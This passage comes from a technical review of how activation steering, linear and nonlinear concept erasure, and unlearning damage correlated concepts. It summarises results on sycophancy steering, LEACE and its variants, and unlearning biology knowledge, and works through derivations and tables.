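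Other results in the same work suggest that much of the benefit comes from setting a trait to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of a second. For pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, this variation averaged 1.51 with simple addition and 0.83 with the orthogonalised method. Setting each trait in turn without orthogonalisation gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second, an average of 0.67. So orthogonalisation spread the interference equally between the two traits but didn't reduce it overall. The variation also fell by more than 60% for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose vectors were already nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.03.

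Ogasawara and colleagues found a more basic obstacle when they plotted their examples along the warmth and sycophancy vectors. The region for warm text without sycophancy was almost empty, even after the transformation. They had meant each set of examples to capture one trait, but they think some examples inherently contain both. The same problem arises when all the nurses in a dataset are women. A formula can compute a point in the empty region, but the examples give little evidence about what the model would write there. The second view suggests writing warm replies that disagree with the user and including them in the estimate, which would add evidence that geometry alone can't provide.

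### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Besides warmth, reducing sycophancy can affect a more useful behavior, which is correcting a wrong answer when given evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes justified from unjustified changes of answer. In one test, the model has answered correctly, and the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, so a change is unjustified. In the other, the model has answered wrongly and receives a note with relevant evidence, presented either neutrally or as the user's own claim, so a change to the correct answer is justified.

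Four models were trained to keep correct answers under pressure, using preference pairs made from each model's own behaviour. Three of them gave in less often on all four sets of questions, but in nine of these twelve combinations of model and question set, they also corrected fewer mistakes after receiving evidence in at least one of the two forms. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where unjustified changes fell by 32.9 percentage points but justified ones fell by 48.9 to 53.7. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training, gave in more often afterwards.

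Training models only to use evidence sometimes made them give in to pressure more often. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of justified corrections rose by 15.0 points, but its rate of giving in to pressure also rose, by 11.7 points. Training models both to use evidence and to resist pressure helped, but the two abilities still didn't improve together in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

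Ma and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They computed a "yielding" direction as the average activation after pressure minus the average without feedback, and an "updating" direction as the average after evidence minus the same baseline. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons with the most influence on yielding were also among the 50 with the most influence on updating.

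This could reflect overlap in the model, which would explain the trade-off, but it could also come from how the directions were computed. Both directions compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so both contain whatever the model represents when a user replies at all. If that shared part were 1.2 times as long as each direction's own part, it would produce a cosine of 0.6 by itself. Comparing pressure and evidence with a neutral reply, such as "thanks", would remove the shared part. The trade-off in the models' answers is real regardless of the cosine.

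Ma and colleagues tried to remove the side effect by orthogonalising each steering vector against the other's original direction, so that steering with one did not change the reading along the other at the edited layer. They tested 36 steering settings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They counted a setting as selective if the model gave in no more often than before and made more justified corrections with both forms of evidence. Orthogonalisation raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. Llama-3.2-3B went from 0 to 3 and Gemma-3-4B from 3 to 5, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 2 to 1. Gemma's best setting used the original vectors. It reduced unjustified changes by 10.3 points and increased justified ones by 6.2 and 9.9 points for the two forms of evidence. The results, which Ma and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that the angle between the vectors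 is part of the problem for some models, but that correcting it is not a general solution.

### Choosing the least damaging edit

Orthogonalisation protects only the concepts that an editor thinks to list. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect all of them at once with a method called COAST. Suppose steering changes an activation from h to x. The reading of a feature with direction f changes by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all features other than the target gives the damage

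J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ, a matrix that records how often features point in similar directions. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so COAST uses activations in their place. It takes Σ to be the second moment of activations on ordinary text, the average of hhᵀ. An activation is roughly a sum of active features, so this version gives more weight to features that are frequent or strong, and it includes features that tend to be active together.

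COAST edits an activation h by minimising J while fixing the cosine between the new activation and the steering direction. It first scales h to length 1. The unit-length activations with the chosen cosine form a circle of latitude around the steering direction, or a higher-dimensional version of one. COAST rotates h straight towards the steering direction until it reaches that latitude, then moves along the latitude in small steps, each in the direction that reduces J fastest. Finally, it restores the activation's original length.

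Nguyen and colleagues steered one safety-related behaviour in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on six 100-question benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. At the same level of steering success, COAST kept accuracy close to the unsteered model's and up to 20% higher than simple addition did. It slowed text generation by at most 4%.

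Most of that advantage appears to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, not from using Σ to account for correlations, at least on these benchmarks. A simpler method, Slerp, makes the same initial rotation and stops there, which is the best solution if damage in every direction counts equally. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's accuracy differed from Slerp's by −0.25 to +0.33 points, and its steering success by −0.7 to +2.1 points.

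Nguyen and colleagues also found that J had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark in one model, which supports using it as a warning of general damage. But they compared weak and strong steering, and almost any measure of distance would grow as accuracy fell. The benchmarks were unrelated to the steered behaviour, so they can't show whether COAST protects the concepts most closely correlated with the target, where the choice of Σ should matter most.

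### Two meanings of least damage

A small example shows what that choice does. Let an activation have two numbers, the amount of "nurse" and the amount of "female", each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let them have a correlation of 0.6 in ordinary text. The second moment is then

Σ = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]

The task is to raise "nurse" by 1 with a shift (1, t), where t is the change in "female". For simplicity, ignore COAST's condition on the activation's length. The damage is

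J = 1 + 1.2t + t²

which is smallest at t = −0.6. The least damaging shift is (1, −0.6), so COAST's measure favours making the activation *less* female.

Someone else might define damage as moving the activation to a place where activations rarely occur. The standard measure of this uses the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ as the weight:

(1 − 1.2t + t²) / 0.64

This is smallest at t = 0.6, so the best shift is now (1, 0.6). This shift also changes "female" because an activation with one more unit of "nurse" has, on average, 0.6 more units of "female".

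| Shift | Damage weighted by Σ | Damage weighted by Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.6) | 0.64 | 3.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| (1, 0.6) | 2.08 | 1.00 |

The two measures rank the three shifts in opposite orders. Orthogonalisation would not resolve this disagreement, because the two directions are already at right angles and only their amounts are correlated. It would give the plain push (1, 0), which ranks second on both measures.

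The shift (1, −0.6) is a whitened version of the "nurse" direction. Multiplying the original "nurse" direction by Σ, the step that undoes whitening, gives (1, 0.6). Sadeghi and Becker found that the best detectors were often weaker at steering, which is a reason for caution about the shift (1, −0.6).

Weighting by Σ treats the correlation as an error to counteract. That is right for a system that screens job applicants, where "nurse" should not carry any information about gender. The edit shifts "female" by −0.6, although the developer wanted gender to stay the same. If later layers add 0.6 units of "female" for every unit of "nurse", they will cancel this shift. Otherwise, the edit biases the model away from "female".

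Weighting by Σ⁻¹ treats the correlation as part of the concept, or at least as part of what makes an activation normal. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly argue that forcing "beautiful" and "kind" apart may distort what the words mean. The weighting also fits the suspicion that orthogonal personality vectors take a model out of its natural range, since it penalizes (1, −0.6) more than three times as heavily as (1, 0.6). The drawback is that typical activations reflect stereotypes. Male nurses are less common than female nurses, but there is nothing wrong with texts about them, and a method that always prefers the typical case would make such texts harder to produce.

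Some of the correlation between warmth and sycophancy should be kept and some removed. A warm reply usually accepts some of what a person says, and removing all of that acceptance may make the steered model cold. But agreeing with a false claim is an error, however often it accompanies warmth. The statistics of the activations can't distinguish these two parts of the correlation, so somebody has to provide examples that distinguish them or state which concept needs protecting.

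COAST (Nguyen et al.) allows the second option because an editor can weight some features more than others. Adding a penalty of 9t² for any change in "female" moves the best shift from (1, −0.6) to (1, −0.06), which is almost the plain push. To protect the final output instead, the editor would have to apply the penalty to the reading of "female" after the later layers, which requires an estimate of W.

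## What concept erasure costs when concepts are correlated

Concept erasure has to meet a stricter condition than steering because no linear classifier should be able to detect the concept afterwards. Suppose we want to make "female" undetectable in a model's representations of biographies where most nurses are women. A classifier that can still identify the nurses can be used to predict their gender better than chance, so erasure must also remove the part of "nurse" that predicts gender. This is true even if the model represents the two concepts as directions at right angles to each other.

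### From one gender direction to LEACE

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from occupation words by subtracting each word vector's component along the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that gender could still be recovered from the resulting vectors, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that debiasing can leave the attribute recoverable. One reason is that a direction built from pairs such as "she" and "he" may differ from the direction between the averages of female-leaning and male-leaning words. If those averages differ by (1, 0.5) and debiasing removes only the first coordinate, a classifier can still use the remaining difference of 0.5.

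Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the subtraction. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the classifier's direction, and repeats this on what is left until new classifiers fail. But a classifier's direction can differ from the difference of means, as probe directions often do, so each round may leave part of the difference behind. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions.

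LEACE relies on a theorem. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. This is equivalent to every coordinate of the activation having zero covariance with the concept's label. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W is the matrix that whitens the activations, and P is the projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. LEACE centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For a single label z, the formula simplifies to

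r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is their covariance with z. If z has two values, c is a multiple of the difference of means. LEACE therefore uses the whitened direction to read how much of the concept is present, and the difference of means to remove it.

Among all edits of the form Px + b that meet the condition, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it is exact only on the data used to fit the formula. Later layers may also recompute the concept from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier ones.

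Some of the damage from erasing a concept is avoidable. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method than LEACE, also makes a concept undetectable to linear classifiers but ignores correlations between the activation's coordinates. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequencies alone. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Part of the increase under LEACE may reflect how much the model needs part-of-speech information, but SAL's additional loss comes from how it edits the activations.

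### Two correlated variables

Let an activation consist of two numbers: z, the concept to erase, and y, the concept to keep. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The covariance of the activation with z is c = (1, ρ), and the whitened reading in the formula works out to z itself. LEACE therefore gives

r(z, y) = (z, y) − z (1, ρ) = (0, y − ρz)

Only y − ρz remains. Its variance is 1 − ρ², and its covariance with y is also 1 − ρ². The share of y's variance that a linear readout can recover is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

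(1 − ρ²)² / (1 − ρ²) = 1 − ρ²

Before the edit, this share was 1.

| Correlation between z and y | Share of y still readable after LEACE |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |

In this example the directions for z and y are at right angles, but the result is the same for any two directions a and b that don't lie on the same line. If the activation is za + yb, LEACE leaves (y − ρz)b, and a linear readout recovers the same share of y as before.

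When two concepts' directions overlap but the concepts are uncorrelated, LEACE can erase one without affecting the other. Suppose a and b have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, and z and y are uncorrelated. Erasing z with LEACE leaves yb, everything the activation contained about y. A cruder edit that ignores the angle and subtracts the whole component along a leaves y(b − 0.6a), so a later layer that reads along b gets only 0.64y.

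On the second view, c = (1, ρ) would count as a contaminated estimate of z because it includes some of y. Balanced examples would give the cleaner direction (1, 0). Removing only (1, 0), however, leaves y intact, and y still predicts ρ² of the variance in z. To remove every linear trace of z from correlated data, an editor has to use c instead.

### Why no method can do better

The limit of 1 − ρ² applies to every method that removes all linear traces of z. To prove this, split y into a part that follows z and a part that doesn't:

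y = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) e

Here e has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z. Now take any edit that leaves every coordinate of the activation uncorrelated with z, and let s be any linear readout of the edited activation, rescaled to variance 1. As a weighted sum of those coordinates, s is also uncorrelated with z. Its correlation with y is therefore

corr(s, y) = ρ · 0 + √(1 − ρ²) corr(s, e)

A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so the square of this one is at most 1 − ρ². LEACE reaches this limit in the two-variable case because it leaves only a multiple of e.

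The proof holds regardless of how the edit works, how many dimensions the activation has or how the concept directions are oriented. It also extends to nonlinear erasure. If an edit makes the activation statistically independent of z, every function of the activation is uncorrelated with z, so the same limit applies to nonlinear readouts of y.

However, the limit concerns variance, and classification accuracy can behave quite differently. Let y and z each be +1 or −1, equally often, with a correlation of 0.8, so that they agree in 90% of cases. After LEACE, the remaining number y − 0.8z takes four values:

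| y | z | Share of cases | y − 0.8z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1.8 |

The sign still gives the correct y every time. But the typical cases are now only 0.4 apart instead of 2, so a little noise is enough to confuse them, while the exceptions are further apart than before. Erasing gender makes it harder to tell a female nurse from a male surgeon, and easier to tell a male nurse from a female surgeon.

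### Typical cases become harder to tell apart

He and colleagues derive the same pattern for noisy data. They measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Let β be how much more common y is when z is present than when it is absent. Suppose that, among examples with the same z, those with and without y differ by Δ standard deviations on average. If the scores are normally distributed, and if erasure leaves Δ unchanged, the AUROC after erasure is

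- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) for pairs that follow the correlation
- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) for pairs that go against it

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.6, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.71 for the first kind of pair and rises to 0.99 for the second. Most pairs with different values of z are of the first kind, so the losses usually outweigh the gains.

They tested this on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick", using activations from four image models. Predictions based only on measurements taken before erasure explained 92 to 96% of the variation in how much a linear classifier lost on pairs with different values of z. These predictions don't use any angle between directions. A regression on the strength of the association alone explained only 41 to 53%.

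The other test was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays after erasing any sign of a chest tube, which indicates that the patient has already been treated. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. Collapsed lungs became harder to detect in treated patients than in untreated ones, as the formula predicts.

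A small neural network's performance fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, because the erasure was incomplete. The strongest attack on the edited activations still detected chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.804.

### The data that set the price

The ρ in the limit is the correlation in the data where z has to be undetectable. An editor may fit LEACE to one dataset and apply it to another, so this correlation may differ from the one in the fitting data. The next table gives the share of each variable's variance that a linear readout can recover in the two-variable case.

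| Correlation in the fitting data | Correlation in the evaluation data | Share of y readable | Share of z readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the evaluation data are balanced, gender (z) can be erased without losing any information about occupation (y). An eraser fitted to correlated data still removes some of y. It also leaves z partly predictable, because what remains is y − 0.6z, which is uncorrelated with z only when the correlation between y and z is 0.6. Fitting the eraser to balanced data fixes both problems. But if the developer then uses that eraser on ordinary biographies, occupation remains fully readable and can still be used to partly predict gender.

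That may be acceptable. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes z only among examples with the same value of y. It keeps whatever y implies about z, so in the two-variable case it gives the same result as fitting on balanced data. On the chest X-rays, this version cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Within groups of patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could detect the tube about as well as after ordinary LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). The advantage was mostly in strongly associated pairs, and over all 85 CelebA pairs it did not pass the significance test the researchers had set in advance.

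Whether to use this version depends on the purpose of the erasure. A hospital that has permission to share diagnoses reveals nothing more by leaving in what a diagnosis implies about treatment. But an employer that wants hiring decisions to be unrelated to gender can't leave in what occupation implies about gender.

### Keeping what predicts a wanted label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method, SPLINCE, that seems to escape the price altogether. It removes every linear trace of z, as LEACE does, but leaves the covariance between the activation and a chosen label y exactly as it was. In the two-variable case it gives

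r(z, y) = (ρ, 1) · (y − ρz) / (1 − ρ²)

Both coordinates are multiples of y − ρz, so they contain no more information about y than LEACE's output does. SPLINCE keeps the covariance with y by scaling up what remains, 1.6 times at ρ = 0.6 and 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. The noise grows by the same factor, so a linear readout still recovers only 1 − ρ² of the variance in y.

Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on the output of either one makes the same predictions, provided the training doesn't penalise large weights. On the X-rays, He and colleagues confirmed this for LEACE and SPLINCE, which differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

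The amplification can help when the layer that reads the activation isn't retrained, or when it is retrained with a penalty on large weights, which favours strong signals. In language models, that layer usually isn't retrained. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and had them predict the next word after phrases such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how strongly it is stereotyped as male and another for how far the word itself means a man, as with "waiter" rather than "waitress". For two of the models, the table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no effect.

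| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE removed the stereotype about as well as LEACE and kept more of the word's actual meaning. In Llama 2, the effect of meaning rose well above its original level, as amplification could be expected to do. So SPLINCE reduces the damage to a fixed readout, but users may still need to check that it hasn't made the wanted signal too strong. It can also distort activations badly, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

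### Close and distant attributes

If the damage from erasure depends on correlation, erasing an attribute should harm the attributes correlated with it more than others. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tests this on CelebA with activations from the image model CLIP. It erases each of the 40 attributes in turn and measures the average loss of accuracy on the five attributes most correlated with it and on the five least correlated. For "Male", the most correlated attribute is "Wearing Lipstick", with a correlation of about −0.8 (the paper gives its size as 0.78 in one place and 0.80 in another). The limit for a correlation of that size is between 0.36 and 0.39.

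Their own method, MANCE, aims to remove nonlinear traces as well. It trains a small neural network to detect the concept and pushes each activation in the direction that makes detection harder. To keep the result close to activations the model normally produces, it moves activations only along directions in which nearby unedited activations vary. A fuller version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes two more directions in which the concept changes the spread of the activations. To see what the restriction on movement contributes, Avitan and colleagues also ran MANCE++ without it. The table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method could edit while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy on the others.

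| Method | Five least correlated | Five most correlated |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 39 | 19 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction | 20 | 3 |

The comparison is cleanest for LEACE, which makes the same edit in both columns, so only the attributes being checked differ. Restricting movement greatly reduced the damage even for the least correlated attributes, so much of the damage without the restriction was avoidable. The unrestricted version also used one step size for every activation, which may explain part of the gap. With the restriction, nearly all of the remaining failures involved correlated attributes.

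These counts are rough because the test set had only 300 images, and one percentage point across five attributes is just 15 answers. The two MANCE++ versions could also stop early, after removing only part of the concept. When MANCE++ erased "Male" while protecting the five least correlated attributes, a new nonlinear probe could find no trace of the concept. When it had to protect the most correlated attributes, even with an allowance of five points, the probe still did 37 points better than always guessing the most common answer, the same as after LEACE alone.

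Avitan and colleagues use correlation as a proxy for overlap between representations, and they did not report the angles between the directions of different attributes. Some of the extra damage to correlated attributes may therefore come from overlap that a better edit could handle. The limit covers only the damage that no edit could avoid.

### Gender in biographies

The two kinds of loss can be hard to separate in practice, as results on the Bias in Bios dataset show. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove only the linear traces of gender from BERT activations, accuracy on 28 professions fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men of the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also widened the gap to 0.158.

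Removing nonlinear traces seems to do far more damage. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses density matching, which looks for a projection that gives the activations for women and men the same distribution, not just the same average. The person editing the model chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best results came from applying LEACE first. The paper compares its method with two earlier ones, FaRM and KRaM, which train neural networks to transform the activations.

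| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Chance baseline | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing the dimensions from 150 to 50 lowered the accuracy of predicting gender by another 1.8 points and occupation accuracy by 11.4 points. FaRM and KRaM hid gender less well than density matching with 150 dimensions, yet their occupation accuracy was 9.9 and 14.1 points lower. Differences this large between methods suggest that a good part of the loss comes from the edit.

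A rough calculation supports this. Saillenfest and Lemberger report that the shares of women and men the unedited classifier assigns to each occupation differ by a total of 0.57 over all occupations. Reassigning half of that, or 28.5% of the smaller gender group, would make the two distributions equal, so gender could no longer be inferred from the predictions. That is about 13% of all biographies. Even if every reassigned prediction had been correct before, accuracy would fall by only 13 points, to about 67%. So the correlation can't account for more than about half of the 26 points lost with 50 dimensions. The loss with 150 dimensions was 14.5 points, which is close to 13, but the unavoidable loss could be smaller than 13 because some of the reassigned predictions would have been wrong anyway.

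The same methods did less harm on a set of tweets with equal numbers of each sentiment and of each of two dialects. The dataset uses dialect as a label for race. FaRM and KRaM reduced the accuracy of detecting race from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. A small drop is expected if the two labels are uncorrelated, but it may also be small because the activations came from a model fine-tuned for sentiment, and because two sentiments are much easier to preserve than 28 occupations.

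Avitan and colleagues report that erasing gender reduced profession accuracy far less on the same biographies. In the middle layers of 13 language models, MANCE++ brought gender detection down to chance, while profession accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. They checked for gender with a small probe trained on 7,200 biographies, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 for training. The smaller loss may mean that restricting the edit works very well, or that the smaller probe missed some of the remaining gender information. Settling this would require testing both methods with the same probe on the same activations.

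## Whether entangled knowledge makes unlearning more damaging

Switching off a steering or erasure edit usually restores the original model, but unlearning changes the weights, so it can affect the model's response to any later input. Unlearning also targets whole domains of knowledge, such as biology, which don't have a single direction. Researchers therefore compare the model's activations on forget-set texts with those on retain-set texts, and call the two sets entangled if their activations are hard to tell apart.

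Two early studies linked this kind of overlap to damage. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models forget invented authors, reported that scores fell faster on other data that was closer to the forget set. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) divided the same data into forget and retain sets in several ways, and found that unlearning was harder when the two sets overlapped more. But each division also changed which examples the model had to forget, and some examples may be harder to forget for reasons other than overlap.

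### Six models trained on the same text

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter language models on the same English Wikipedia text, but varied how much each model separated biology from other subjects. They then unlearned biology, which made up about 3.7% of the training text, in all six.

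To separate biology, they used selective gradient masking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had developed this method to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model, which developers could then delete. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls where in a network each kind of data is learned. In every layer, Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. While masking was on, training followed three rules:

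- Biology articles updated only the reserved part.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the model learned to do without it.
- The remaining articles updated the whole model as usual.

Each model trained with masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its steps, and normally before that. The experiment used masking only for the separation it produces, so the reserved part stayed in the model after training, whereas Shilov and colleagues deleted it.

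They checked the separation by averaging the final-layer activations for each passage into one vector and comparing the clouds of vectors for different subjects. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the clouds after a nonlinear transformation, so it also detects differences in shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over random directions. By all three measures, more masking separated biology further from other subjects, with the largest jump between 40% and 60% masking. The distance between two groups of subjects that masking treated alike also grew, but by a quarter to a third as much.

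The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the model's loss on biology, especially for words it predicts confidently, while training it on other text.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes middle-layer activations for biology towards random directions and holds those for other text near their original values.

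They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning that the probability of the correct next token had typically fallen by about a third. The table shows how much the loss on the knowledge to keep had risen by then, for the most separated models and the one trained without masking. The related subjects are medicine, chemistry and earth science, which none of the unlearning methods trained on.

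| Method | Cost to unrelated subjects | Cost to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Lower, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The evidence is strongest for WGA, where the model without masking suffered the most damage at every level of forgetting. For WDR, the error ranges overlapped on unrelated subjects too. Its training objective contains no reference to biology, which may be why separating biology helped so little. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as WDR, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models, although its measured separation was much smaller.

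Another possible reason RMU does little damage is that it removes knowledge only shallowly. When Shilov and colleagues retrained a model on biology after RMU, it regained its original performance after 13 million tokens. A model from which they had deleted the part reserved for biology needed 92 million. Two models with the same loss on biology may therefore differ in how much they have forgotten.

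This is stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide, because the text, the forget set and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. But besides changing the overlap between clouds, masking moves knowledge of biology into a small set of weights and trains the rest of the network to work without them. Unlearning might do less damage because it can destroy those weights without harming other subjects. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models. They also trained only one model at each level, so chance differences in training could explain small departures from the trend.

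The experiment suggests that overlap in the model makes side effects worse, as the first view holds. It can't support that view's other claim, that correlated text causes the overlap, because all six models learned from the same text. It does show that developers can reduce overlap without changing the text, although masking slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6% in Shilov and colleagues' experiments.

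### Correlated facts in the training data

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) varied the correlation in the training data itself, using artificial facts and a model with only 31 million parameters. Each fact, such as "Alexander works at Microsoft", linked a subject to a value, and every subject had six kinds of fact. In one version of the data, the first two kinds were perfectly correlated, so a subject's value for one determined its value for the other. The researchers then made the model "forget" the first kind by training it to give the same answer for every subject.

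With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, the model forgot the first kind of fact but kept the second almost intact. With low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change, it lost more of the second. The side effect therefore depended on how the weights were updated, even though the two kinds of fact were perfectly correlated in the training data. The forgotten facts could still be inferred from the surviving ones. Strict erasure would not allow this, because at a correlation of 1 the 1 − ρ² limit is zero and nothing of the second kind could remain. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that full fine-tuning changed the model's output without removing the original information.

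Unlearning caused damage even in a version of the data where all the facts were independent of each other. The model initially got about 95% of the facts right, but after it forgot one kind, its accuracy on the rest fell to between 70% and 80%. The model was close to the limit of what it could store, so even unrelated facts may have had to share weights. It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which learn far more varied data.

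### Damage close to the forgotten examples

Wybitul and colleagues measured the average damage to each domain. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, look at individual examples. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, because some predictions should change when data are removed. The damage that retraining would have avoided was concentrated on examples whose representations were close to those of the forgotten examples. They call this localised collateral forgetting.

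They prove this for linear regression, where the model predicts x · θ from an example's representation x and weights θ. Suppose the example to forget is x_f and the model's prediction for it is off by e_f. Gradient ascent increases this error by changing the weights at each step:

θ ← θ + 2η e_f x_f

where η is the step size. The same step changes the error on another example x_q by

2η e_f (x_q · x_f)

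Every step moves the weights along x_f, so the total change in this error is also proportional to x_q · x_f. The original errors on the two examples are almost uncorrelated when there are many data points. The change therefore raises the expected squared error by its own average square, and the damage compared with retraining is approximately

C σ² (x_q · x_f)²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, and C depends on the forgotten example and the steps taken but not on x_q. If all the representations have the same length, the damage to an example with a cosine of 0.6 to the forgotten one is four times the damage to an example with a cosine of 0.3. There is almost no damage to an example at right angles to the forgotten one.

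Dolgova and Stich also analyse unlearning with random labels, which trains a classifier to give arbitrary answers for the forgotten examples. Here the damage depends on how much of x_q lies in the space spanned by all of those examples. Further training on the whole retain set can repair the predictions for the retained examples, but the model may still misclassify new examples close to the forgotten ones. Testing only on the retain set would miss this damage.

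In their main experiment, they trained an image classifier on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, then made it unlearn half the training images of couches. Influence unlearning, one of the methods in the table, estimates how the deleted images affected the weights and reverses that effect. The table gives the accuracy on images the model should still recognise.

| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
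|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted images | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |

Influence unlearning lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points over all retained images but by 25 points on retained couches, so most of the damage doesn't show up in the average. Dolgova and Stich's own remedy, the local teacher, is a small network trained on the retained images closest to the deleted ones. They use its predictions as targets for the deleted images. Good targets evidently depend on nearby data, since a teacher trained on randomly chosen images recognised only 0.3% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.9% for the local teacher and 47.4% for the retrained model.

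### Predicting the damage in language models

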